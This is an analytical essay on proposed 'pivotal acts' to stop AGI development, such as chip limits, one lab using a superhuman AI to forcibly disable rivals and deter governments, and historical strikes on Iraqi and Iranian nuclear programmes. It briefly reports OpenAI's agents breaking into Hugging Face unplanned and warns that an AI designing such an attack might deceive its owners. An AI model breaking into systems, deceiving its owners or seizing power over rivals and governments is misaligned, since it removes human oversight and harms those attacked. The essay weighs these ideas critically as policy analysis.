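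A fixed limit on AI chips can quickly become less effective as algorithms improve. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Those 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ of the calculations used in AI training per second. At 40% of that speed, 16 of them would perform about 2 × 10²³ in a year. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so 16 chips would need about 20 years to train it. If better algorithms cut the number of calculations needed to a third each year, then in less than three years the same chips could train an equally capable model within a year. The same arithmetic applies to a model that could destroy the world, which is why the treaty would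 also restrict research into better algorithms.

However efficient training becomes, there must be some minimum amount of computing power needed to train a dangerous AI. A limit set below that minimum could stay fixed forever, but nobody knows what the minimum is. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that the minimum for running a general intelligence could be very low, though training one might take much more.

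After a one-time act, the danger returns when engineers have rebuilt enough chips or found good enough algorithms, whether or not anyone has solved alignment by then. Continuing prevention can last until someone decides it is safe to stop, which is what Yudkowsky meant by an "unlock". It therefore does much better on the exit test, if the people in charge can recognise when alignment is solved and are willing to give up their control.

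Destroying AI chips or the factories that make them doesn't guarantee that researchers will use the added time well. One participant in these discussions thought that a world with the hardware of the 2010s would be reasonably safe, but did not know how to turn years of scarce hardware into progress on alignment. Many researchers expect alignment to become easier once they have more capable AIs to study and to help them. If they are right, ten years without large computers could produce much less progress than ten ordinary years of safety research. People could still use the time to develop mathematical theory, work on smaller models or negotiate a safer way to resume.

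To continue prevention, the actor must also survive. Yudkowsky's standard for a successful act accounts for the reactions of governments and of everyone who would try to shut the actor down or build hidden clusters. If an AI melted every GPU and a government then seized the AI, factories could reopen and the act would be only a one-time delay. Critics replied that an actor strong enough to prevent this would be close to running the world, and might as well set up permanent protection. Defenders thought that an AI built for a few narrow physical tasks would still be much easier to align than one that could police the whole world.

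Factories are the easiest part of this system to control because they cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. For the same reasons, one participant doubted that an attack would drive advanced chipmaking underground, but still thought negotiated limits would be far better than destruction. States could watch a few dozen large sites for decades if they agreed to. Without an agreement, someone would have to keep the factories closed against the wishes of their owners and the governments that protect them.

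## One laboratory shutting down all the others by force

A single AI company with a superhuman AI that followed orders might use it, on the company's own authority, to disable every other AI project in the world and prevent new ones. This plan could pass the reach test because nobody else has to agree to it. The backlash test is much harder to pass because the people affected include every other AI company, their customers and the governments that protect them.

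Some of the backlash would come before the act, from anyone who learned of the plan or suspected it. Rivals might race harder or try sabotage, and the company's staff and allies might leave. Afterwards, police could arrest the team, a government could seize the AI or retaliate, developers could rebuild in secret, and the public might come to see AI safety as an excuse for taking power.

Reducing one kind of backlash to the plan tends to worsen the other. If the company keeps the plan secret, its act takes every government by surprise. Publishing the plan and the rules it will enforce lets governments know what to expect, but also gives them time to stop the company.

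### What the plan does to the company and its rivals

Andrew Critch argued in detail against such plans in 2022. Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought that the first company with safe AGI should shut down the others by force, and more whose jokes about it were hard to interpret. Critch counted as force any method that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. This includes hacking rivals to destroy their data and sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware. It also includes flooding the media with AI-written campaigns until the authorities close the rivals down, even though the closure itself would be legal.

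According to Critch, much of the damage starts years before the company can carry out its plan. It has to hire people who will accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. These employees will distrust other institutions, which will then stop cooperating with them. As the company grows, its employees no longer all know each other, and some leave for competitors. A new employee with ordinary doubts starts to look like a possible traitor. When a powerful AI arrives, the team feels pressure to use it before competitors can shut the company down or prepare a defence, which makes it harder to tell colleagues that the AI isn't ready.

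In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that a chief executive might worry about the company's own employees. Employees who would break into other companies for the greater good may have their own idea of what that is, and one of them might sneak out with a thumb drive and use the AI against the employer.

Rivals who hear of the plan learn that the winner will control everyone's AI and decide whose approach to safety the world uses, and that the company is willing to invade their property. The rivals' staff could reasonably fear for their safety if an attack on their hardware went wrong. Critch expects this to make rivals more desperate and less careful. The fear is plausible, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without any person planning it. Governments have a similar reason to worry, because a company would have to cross their borders to destroy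 hardware worldwide.

Critch bases this prediction on general knowledge of how organisations behave and gives no example of a company where it happened. Many armies train people for drastic action and keep their discipline for decades, but soldiers have legal authority and a chain of command, and they answer to someone outside their unit. A company planning to attack its competitors would lack most of this and would probably have to work in secret.

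### The argument Critch rejects

Critch sets out the case for such plans in three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
3. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepts the first two steps, but would reword the second to say that "the world" allows the other projects to continue. The original wording assumes that only the first group can stop them, and Critch thinks this assumption is where the argument goes wrong. A company could instead show influential outsiders what its AI can do and let them help arrange regulation. The company would probably have surprising AI abilities to show them well before it had AGI.

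Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware quickly in an emergency, such as an AGI leaking onto the internet, because the alternatives include explosives. But he objects to AI companies doing it. An AI that carries out an attack on this scale, or even just designs one, might be deceiving its owners, and nobody yet knows how to rule that out.

So the third step doesn't follow from the other two, but the outsiders might still fail. If a company gave its demonstrations and governments did nothing, force could again be defended as a last resort. Critch would then have to reply that the intention to use force does harm in the meantime.

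In 2022, Critch was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold this view. Their public position in 2026 was even further from it, judging by the headline of Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But rivals can't inspect a company's intentions. An AI able to shut down every competitor is frightening whether or not its owners plan to use it that way, and more so if many people in the field say they should.

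### A race between two developers

*Claim*, a short post on the EA Forum, models how a pivotal act could encourage racing. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race towards advanced AI or hold back. Both get 0 if neither races and −1 if there is a catastrophe. The first developer to build safe AI gets *u*₁, and its rival gets a smaller amount, *u*₂. Racing leads to catastrophe with probability *p*.

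Suppose first that whoever builds a safe AI immediately takes control of all other AI development. The world then runs the risk *p* only once, even if both developers race. Each is equally likely to win, so if all goes well a racer can expect *m*, the average of *u*₁ and *u*₂. The payoffs to one developer are:

- (1 − *p*)*m* − *p* if both race
- (1 − *p*)*u*₁ − *p* if it races alone
- (1 − *p*)*u*₂ − *p* if only its rival races
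- 0 if neither races

Without a pivotal act, the loser of the race builds its AI too, and the world has to survive both. The first payoff becomes (1 − *p*)²(1 + *m*) − 1, and the others stay the same. With *u*₁ = 1, *u*₂ = 0.8 and *p* = 20%, all chosen for illustration, the payoffs are:

| Outcome for one developer | Winner controls all AI | Both AIs get built |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.52 | 0.22 |
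| It races alone | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Only its rival races | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Neither races | 0 | 0 |

If the winner will control all AI, a developer whose rival races does better by racing too, since 0.52 is more than 0.44. This holds for any *p* below 100%, because *m* is always larger than *u*₂. Mutual racing is therefore always an equilibrium, meaning neither developer gains by changing only its own choice. Mutual restraint is also an equilibrium if *p* is at least *u*₁/(1 + *u*₁), which is 50% with these numbers.

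If both AIs will get built, a developer whose rival is racing does best to race too only when *p* is below (*m* − *u*₂)/(1 + *m*), or about 5.3%. Between 5.3% and 50%, one developer races and the other doesn't, though each would rather be the one racing. Above 50%, neither races.

The post used Mathematica for its algebra and says the results were not checked carefully. The thresholds are correct, but one conclusion is wrong. The post claims that mutual restraint is never a trembling-hand equilibrium if the winner will control all AI. Such an equilibrium remains stable when each player has a tiny chance of choosing the wrong move by accident. Mutual restraint meets this test whenever racing alone is strictly worse than holding back, which here means whenever *p* is above 50%. At *p* = 60%, a developer should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 83% likely to race, so a tiny chance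 of an accidental move would not change its choice.

The model also supports the post's title claim, that credible plans for a pivotal act may drive races, less than it first seems to. At *p* = 20%, the pivotal act leads both developers to race instead of one, but the chance of catastrophe is 20% either way because the world takes the risk only once. When *p* is below 5.3%, both developers race anyway, and the act makes the world safer by preventing the second AI. The act makes things worse only when *p* is above 50%, where it allows a mutual race that would not otherwise happen.

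A more serious problem is the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. Two developers in a hurry will probably both cut corners. If so, a developer should join the race only when doing so reduces the world's chance of survival by a fraction smaller than the same (*m* − *u*₂)/(1 + *m*). With *u*₂ = 0.8, it would accept a fall in that chance from 80% to about 76%. If it thinks a rival's victory would be no better for it than the status quo, so that *u*₂ = 0, it would accept a fall to 53%. If it expects the winner to treat it badly and *u*₂ is −0.5, it would accept a fall to 32%.

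This fits Critch's argument better than the original game does. If a company plans to shut down its rivals, they have a reason to value its victory less and will take bigger risks to prevent it. A believable promise to share the benefits and otherwise leave rivals alone would have the opposite effect, but it is hard to believe one from a company preparing to destroy their hardware.

### Why wouldn't a government seize the AI?

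In the late 2021 discussion where Yudkowsky defended "melt all GPUs" as an example of a pivotal act, a questioner asked whether a major government would back the team. Without that backing, the questioner expected the nearest authority to arrest the team and confiscate its AI as soon as the act occurred, then force the team to use it for other goals.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to find and melt every GPU on Earth without hurting anyone could probably melt other things without much more difficulty. Demonstrating that ability could also serve as a threat, since a government that saw its chips melt overnight might hesitate to send the police.

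But he conceded that he could not see a realistic way for anyone to get into that position, even with alignment solved. He did not expect the owners of the leading companies, or their local governments, to knowingly go along with any deliberate pivotal act. The best he could imagine was Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, forming an isolated team or making an emergency pact with the government of Singapore. He thought this political problem looked "a lot less impossible" than alignment, but said he did not know how to solve it.

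The questioner doubted that Singapore's backing would be enough. Larger governments would be strongly tempted to seize the AI and the team, and Singapore would be under enormous legal and diplomatic pressure after helping to destroy so much of other people's property. Someone else suggested that Singapore would be a less attractive target if it had an ally that could find and melt any object. The questioner also worried that even if a miracle solved alignment, the political problem might remain because nobody had been working on it.

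Yudkowsky's answer on deterrence applies only once the AI can carry out the threat. A government can intervene long before that, as the American government did in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including those living in the United States, access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off all access to both models late on Friday, June 12.

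Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make Anthropic supply a model on the Pentagon's terms. Fortune's *The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic was the first real test* (2026) called this option "a sort of soft nationalization". Commenting on the government's clashes with Anthropic, the newsletter Interconnects wrote that if a private company tries to control the government, the government will push back harder.

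Neither case involved a pivotal act, and Anthropic obeyed the June order. A company with an overwhelmingly powerful AI might refuse such an order, so these cases are weak evidence about what would happen after the act. They do suggest that a company in the United States would have trouble preparing a pivotal act without attracting official attention.

Deterring governments also requires more from the AI than melting chips does. The AI would have to protect the team from arrest, choose threats that officials would believe, and survive whatever governments tried next, possibly including nuclear weapons. That makes the AI harder to align, and the public would have to trust its owners with far more power than the ability to destroy chips.

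### Living with the result

Even if the deterrence works and nobody seizes the AI, other states will have learned that a superhuman AI can disarm them overnight, which gives them a strong reason to want their own. They could hide their researchers, keep their plans off computers and look for methods that don't need the forbidden chips. The air strikes on nuclear programmes in Iraq and Iran offer some evidence of how states react to attempts to disarm them by force. One critic of unilateral acts expected the surprise to destroy trust and increase conflict so much that the risk of extinction would rise even if superhuman AI arrived later.

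A taboo on AI safety could be nearly as harmful, because the shutdown is meant to give alignment researchers time to work. If a company says it destroyed the world's AI industry for safety, people who lost their jobs and savings may blame everyone who works on the subject. Universities might stop studying it, and governments might refuse to discuss it. The shutdown would then fail the exit test even though the chips remained destroyed.

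It is hard to say how strongly the public would react. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, Yudkowsky argued in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that movements that turn to violence lose public sympathy and then fail. A commenter cited a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of experiments in which people read news articles about protests. Nonviolent protest increased support for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Violent protest had an average effect of −0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.12), so it clearly gained less support but may not have lost any. However, the people reading those articles hadn't lost anything themselves, whereas a forced shutdown would cost many people money. By Yudkowsky's figures, Nvidia alone was worth $4.5 trillion at the time, and much of that value would vanish with its customers' chips.

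Yudkowsky mainly argues in the essay that people tolerate force far better when they can predict and avoid it. In a well-run country, citizens know who may use force against them and how to avoid it. A company that suddenly attacks data centres adds a new, unpredictable source of force. A commenter objected that force can follow rules without coming from the state, citing the English Parliament's war against Charles I. A company could likewise publish its rules and apply them evenly, but people could avoid punishment only if it published them before acting, and its rivals and the government would read them too.

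The essay's practical argument against private violence is that it doesn't work, because other companies would buy the chips that the victim no longer needed. That argument doesn't apply to a company that could stop all the others at once. Even so, Yudkowsky concluded that only legal force can solve the problem of superintelligence, which leaves little room for a private company to use force on its own.

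### If the alternative is extinction

Defenders of pivotal acts expect that somebody will destroy the world within months or a few years of the first AGI unless somebody else prevents it. If they are right, furious governments and a ruined reputation are problems to manage, and the act's unpopularity is a weak reason to reject it.

Let *b* be the world's chance of survival if nobody attempts the act, *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds and the world survives, and *f* the chance of survival if the attempt fails. The attempt is worthwhile if

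*s* + (1 − *s*)*f* > *b*.

Suppose an attempt has a 30% chance of success, and success ensures survival. Someone who puts the chance of survival at 10% without the attempt and 5% after a failed one should favour the attempt, which raises the chance to about 34%. Someone who puts those chances at 70% and 50% should oppose it, because it lowers the chance of survival to 65%. These numbers are invented, but much of the dispute between Yudkowsky and Critch is about how well the world would do without a drastic act by one group. Critch thinks there are many workable ways to regulate AI without one.

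The inequality leaves out the backlash to the plan before the act, which occurs even if the company never gets the chance to act. Suppose the chance of survival is normally 50%, and the company has a one in five chance of building superhuman AI first. If the act would then raise survival to 65%, this adds three percentage points to the overall chance of survival. But if fear and racing lower survival to 46% in the other four cases out of five, that reduces it by 3.2 points, and the plan does slightly more harm than good. A company could try to avoid this by making no plan until it was clearly ahead, but its rivals might still suspect that any leader would make one.

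Each company would also judge these probabilities for itself, so the most pessimistic company, or the one most confident in its own AI, would decide for everybody. If five companies could carry out the act and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it should, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would go ahead by mistake.

In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky himself said that the difficulty of a pivotal act includes everything the team must do, before or after building the AI, to carry out the act and make its result last. Melting some chips may therefore be one of the hardest pivotal acts, even though it looks easy, because the team would also have to hold out against the world's governments until alignment is solved.

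One reader replied to Critch that technical and political ability can partly replace each other. Someone with an aligned, godlike AI would need no allies and someone who ruled the whole world would need no AI, but everyone else needs some of both. A company could make up for a weaker AI with the support of a powerful government, and Altman has said it might be better for AGI to be a government project, though he thought this unlikely. A government that took on such a project would expect to decide what the AI was used for, and its rivals would be other states.

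## Air strikes and inspections against nuclear programmes in Iraq and Iran

States have used force several times to stop another state's nuclear programme, and these cases are some of the best evidence on how long forcible interventions last. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors and sanctions kept Iraq from restarting its programme until the American-led invasion of 2003. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, and in December 2026 the United States and Iran were still exchanging strikes.

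A state that wants a nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which it can make in a reactor, or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope that bombs use. Enrichment raises that share, typically to about 90% for a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, inspects civilian sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons.

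### Israel's strike on Osirak

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, usually called Osirak, before it had started operating. The attack took less than two minutes and Israel had no casualties. Supporters of preventive strikes have cited it as a success ever since.

Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, argues that it gained little, partly because the reactor was a poor source of plutonium. Iraq had wanted another design that could have supplied five to eight bombs a year, but France sold it a less suitable one. Estimates of how much plutonium this reactor could have made vary enormously:

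| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq, in 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| US Congressional Research Service | Not stated | 10 to 30 years for one warhead |

Five kilograms is enough only for a very sophisticated design, so a first Iraqi bomb would probably have needed more.

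Iraq would also have had to hide the work from French technicians, who were always at the site, and from IAEA inspectors, who were due to visit as often as every two weeks. According to Reiter, diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving heavy radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used far more fuel than ordinary research, and France could have stopped supplying fuel.

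Critics of the inspections, including the former IAEA official Roger Richter, pointed out that Iraq could shut inspectors out, as it did for a few months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed throughout and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. However, after invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to make a bomb from its reactor fuel, which was under inspection. The Gulf War cut the programme short.

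The strike led Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium and to work in secret. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, said in 2003 that the programme had employed about 400 people and cost $400 million before the strike, and then grew to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Hamza gave conflicting accounts of other matters, so these figures may be unreliable. But Reiter also concludes that after the strike Saddam Hussein committed more resources to the programme and hid it.

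Using newer Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer finds in *Revisiting Osirak* that the strike triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The new programme was grossly inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. Reiter, by contrast, reports that Saddam ordered scientists to build one in December 1979, before the strike. Both accounts could be largely right if that order had little practical effect until the strike gave Saddam a reason to spend heavily on the programme.

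Others think the delay caused by the strike was very useful. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that it had set Iraq back by up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, formerly of the US National Security Council, argued that even a temporary setback was enough, because it kept Iraq from having a bomb during the Gulf War, and sanctions and inspections after the war prevented it from ever getting one.

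Rough estimates of how long the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb depend heavily on how quickly the reactor could have produced plutonium. By 1991, Iraq's secret plants were on course to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium by about 1995. Suppose that without the strike, the reactor had started up in 1982 and Iraq had evaded every inspection. By Israel's estimate, Iraq would have had enough plutonium for a bomb within a year, so the strike delayed a bomb by about 12 years. By the Congressional Research Service's estimate, it would have taken until some time between 1992 and 2012, so the strike delayed a bomb by at most three years and may have brought it up to 17 years closer.

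Pollack's argument can hold even if the delay was fairly small, but it depends on Saddam having invaded Kuwait and lost a war before finishing the bomb. Nobody planning the 1981 strike could have counted on that. Had he not invaded, the secret programme might well have succeeded in the 1990s.

### Iraq under inspection and sanctions

UN inspectors who entered Iraq after the Gulf War were surprised by how extensive its hidden nuclear programme was, according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. Ten years after the strike on Osirak, the attackers' intelligence services had missed much of what Iraq built in response, and the wartime bombing had missed some of it.

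Iraq had just lost a war, so the inspectors got far more access than a state would normally grant. They uncovered the main enrichment sites and oversaw the destruction of equipment. While they worked, the UN Security Council kept severe sanctions in place, which restricted the money and imports Iraq needed to rebuild and gave Saddam a reason to stay disarmed. Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for Iraq's weapons in 2004, told senators that Saddam's top priority after 1991 had been to end the sanctions, as PBS (2004) reported.

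Duelfer testified that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that investigators had found "no evidence" of a restart, according to RFE/RL. Twelve years of pressure had removed most of Iraq's ability to build a bomb, but Duelfer thought that Saddam probably still meant to resume weapons work if the UN ever lifted sanctions.

Duelfer's Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq refused long-term monitoring until November 1993, expecting sanctions to continue for as long as inspectors remained. This was awkward for the policy, because monitoring has to last a long time to be useful and Iraq saw its length as a punishment.

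The inspectors left in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing, and stayed away for almost four years. By 2000 the sanctions were eroding too, according to The Independent. Saddam had begun meeting regularly with the country's atomic energy commission, and money from the UN's oil-for-food programme was helping to strengthen Iraqi science. But a former scientist at the commission told the Iraq Survey Group that many colleagues had left in 1999 because conditions were poor.

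Iraq did not restart its nuclear programme while the inspectors were away. This suggests that the earlier destruction, the loss of skilled staff and the remaining sanctions could prevent a restart for some years without inspections. It is weaker evidence that they would have done so for another ten years, because sanctions were weakening and Saddam was still interested in the programme.

The inspectors' absence also did serious harm. According to the Carnegie Endowment, US intelligence agencies believed before October 2002 that war, inspections and later military action had destroyed most of Iraq's capacity, but they found it very difficult to judge the state of the programmes without inspections. That October, an official estimate wrongly concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and could have a bomb by the end of the decade. Inspectors returned in November, and in March 2003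 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that they had found no sign of a revival. The United States and its allies invaded about two weeks later.

The most successful of these interventions ended in a war, partly because the governments enforcing it did not believe it had worked. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a programme has ended or is well hidden.

The sanctions greatly harmed Iraq's people. The economy was at its worst in 1995, and Duelfer wrote that inspectors saw decay and corruption as they travelled around the country. The death toll is disputed. A UNICEF survey in 1999 led to a widely quoted estimate of 500,000 extra child deaths, but later surveys found no comparable rise, and the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that Iraq's government had manipulated the original figures. The 2003 war then killed well over 100,000 civilians. In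 an article about Iran, Braut-Hegghammer wrote that in this period air strikes were largely ineffectual, containment crumbled and regime change proved disastrous. The first two judgements seem somewhat harsh, since Iraq built no bomb, but containment was certainly weakening.

### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22 with strikes on the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The Israeli and American attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The twelve-day war killed more than 1,000 people in Iran and 33 in Israel, according to their governments.

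Early estimates of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months, in a leaked US Defense Intelligence Agency report, to about two years, according to other American officials. In May 2026, Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters on later US intelligence assessments. Before the strikes, analysts thought that Iran could probably build a bomb in three to six months if it tried, and afterwards they raised the estimate to nine months to a year. By these estimates, the strikes added about six months.

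The gain was so small partly because the bombs had destroyed enrichment plants but not all the uranium Iran had already enriched. The IAEA could not verify the whereabouts of some 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. It believed about half had been in tunnels at Isfahan. Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90% is done by the time it reaches 60%, so a small hidden plant might be able to do the rest.

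Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the strikes. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities, according to a statement to the agency's board by its director general, Rafael Grossi (IAEA, 2025). A year later they had less access. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in the latest quarter they inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. The United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had been unable to track Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half.

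The bombing of Iran in June 2025 prevented IAEA inspectors from finding out what was in a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on June 12, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. The attack may have hit the plant. In November 2026, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

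Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites impossible. The four Western powers rejected this, saying there was no technical obstacle. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that the agency's board voted 23 to 3 in September to refer Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China among those opposed. Both can veto Security Council action, so the referral is unlikely to lead to any. Iran's president said that the country would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, which meant that Iran was now bargaining over inspections that had once been routine.

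The six months that the first strikes gained didn't lead to a settlement. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against targets including Gulf states, and disrupted shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about 20% of the world's oil. This caused a global energy crisis. In May, the IAEA (2026) reported, a drone damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, and the plant needed backup diesel generators. By late August, the war was also draining American military stocks, according to *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026).

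Two months into this second war, the estimated time Iran would need to build a bomb had not changed. According to Slattery and colleagues, American forces had concentrated on conventional targets, although Israel hit some important nuclear sites. Some analysts also thought that few large nuclear targets remained that anyone could destroy easily and safely. Much of the uranium was probably too deep for American bombs to reach, and US officials considered sending troops to get it. In each further round of bombing, the attacker has already hit the easy targets, and a hunt for the last hidden AI chips would face the same problem.

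An agreement came closer to dealing with the uranium. In a memorandum signed on June 17, 2026, Iran agreed to at least dilute its enriched stock under IAEA supervision while it negotiated with the United States over enrichment itself. In return, the United States promised to end sanctions. But fighting resumed about two weeks after the announcement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reports that in July, US intelligence analysts saw the two countries as stuck between peace and war and did not expect the continuing strikes to soften Iran's position.

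Talks revived in November, when President Donald Trump called new attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress, but the talks had stalled again by early December. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that the two sides were still exchanging strikes, that the United States was blockading Iranian ports and that Iran was claiming attacks on ships in the strait.

It is unclear how much Iran has rebuilt. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes alarm about Pickaxe Mountain, a nuclear site that Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike. The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts* reports that by June 2026, Western officials thought Iran was more likely to secretly pursue a bomb than before the first strikes. The attacks had shown Iran's leaders how vulnerable they were without a bomb. They had also killed Khamenei, who had declared nuclear weapons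 forbidden under Islam, although outsiders had long disagreed about how firm that commitment was.

Iran's programme may still be weaker than the official timeline suggests. Israel has killed many of its leading nuclear scientists, and David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, told Reuters that this made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. Albright said that bombs can destroy know-how, though not knowledge. Years of practical experience may be lost when a scientist dies, even if the physics is in textbooks. Strikes on air defences also made Iran's nuclear sites easier to attack again, as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio stressed.

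### Delay, motive and visibility

| | Osirak strike, 1981 | Iraq, 1991–2003 | Iran since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time gained | Disputed: up to about 15 years, or possibly less than none | At least 12 years without a restart | About six months, by US intelligence estimates |
| Target's motivation | Probably rose | Persisted, but ending sanctions came first | Probably rose |
| Outside visibility | Very poor for the new secret programme | Good until 1998, then poor until late 2002 | Lost at the bombed sites and for the uranium |
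| Further action | A war ten years later exposed the programme | Continuous sanctions, with inspections and occasional bombing | A second war within nine months, then repeated strikes |

These figures for time gained measure different things. The Iranian estimate is the extra time Iran would need to build a bomb after deciding to do so, and US intelligence agencies believed that Iran had halted its work on a warhead in 2003. A strike can make a bomb take longer to build and still bring it closer if the strike makes a decision to build one more likely.

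If a state has a chance *q* each year of deciding to build a bomb, and then needs *t* years to build it, the average wait for a bomb is about 1/*q* + *t*. With *q* at 5% and *t* at 4.5 months, the middle of the range before the strikes, the wait is 20.4 years. Adding six months to *t* makes it 20.9 years, but if *q* also rises to 10%, the wait falls to about 10.9 years. Even a rise in *q* from 5% to 5.13% would cancel the six-month delay. The 5% is invented, but the example shows why a small technical delay is a poor reason to strike a state that has not yet decided to build a bomb.

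The extra six months are worth more if attackers can see the target's decision and use the time to respond. That requires knowing what the target is doing, which became harder after the strikes. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that attacks can drive a programme underground and create a false sense of security.

The effort in Iraq after 1991 gained the most time and, for seven years, gave outsiders the clearest view of the nuclear programme. Iraq's defeat gave inspectors access, and the hope of ending sanctions gave Saddam a reason to avoid being caught. The strikes of 1981 and 2025 had neither advantage. Inspectors deserve only part of the credit, because they were let in only after a major war and worked under the threat of another. Inspections without a defeat or sanctions might have failed.

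None of these interventions did well on the exit test, which is Braut-Hegghammer's question of what the time gained by an attack is for. Israel had no way to keep Iraq disarmed after 1981. The sanctions on Iraq could end safely only if Saddam lost interest in the bomb or lost power, and the policy gave him little reason to lose interest. The United States and Iran came close to a usable exit in June 2026 but had yet to agree on the hardest issues.

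### How much of this applies to AI

Like an enrichment plant, a large AI data centre is expensive, uses special equipment and is hard to hide. Bombing it would also leave behind its most valuable output, the trained model, just as bombing Iran's plants left the uranium. The model is a file of numbers called weights. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Unlike uranium, they can also be copied and kept in many places at once.

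The danger from Iran's missing uranium is also limited, since 440 kilograms is enough for about ten bombs. The owner of a hidden copy of a dangerous AI, by contrast, could make more copies and run as many as the available chips allow. Destroying chips would still help, since the AI can't run without them. But ordinary companies own AI chips in many countries, so an attacker would have to find far more sites and would harm many more innocent owners. If an attacker had an independent 90% chance of finding each of ten hidden projects, the chance of finding them all would be only about 35%.

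An enforcer can also keep using the same nuclear limits, because a simple bomb still needs about as much highly enriched uranium as it did in 1981. Limits on AI chips, however, would have to keep tightening as algorithms improve.

Sanctions might work better against AI than they did against Iraq. Iraq could buy parts and materials from many suppliers, whereas TSMC alone makes most of the world's advanced chips. A state that lost its data centres and could not buy replacements would have great trouble building its own chip industry. The sanctions' success would depend on the chipmakers and their governments joining the embargo, and on the state not already having a large hidden stock of chips.

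An attack may also do less to motivate AI developers than it would to motivate Iran. Iran may never have decided to build a bomb, so an attack could lead it to do so, whereas the leading AI developers are already trying to build more powerful systems as fast as they can. An attack could still bring in governments that had left AI to private companies, much as the attack on Osirak seems to have turned a modest Iraqi nuclear programme into a huge one. A military AI project would probably also publish less and keep inspectors out.

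Iraq and Iran were each much weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons, yet Iran was still able to cause a global energy crisis. The United States and China, the leading countries in AI, both have nuclear weapons and Security Council vetoes, so neither could be put in Iraq's position of 1991 without a catastrophic war. They are more likely to threaten each other's data centres. Inspecting AI sites by agreement would avoid a war, but it would also lack the pressure of defeat that made Iraq accept inspectors. The false alarm about Iraq in 2002 is more directly relevant, because an illegal training run could look much like ordinary business from outside, and governments without inspectors might go to war over a violation that had never happened.

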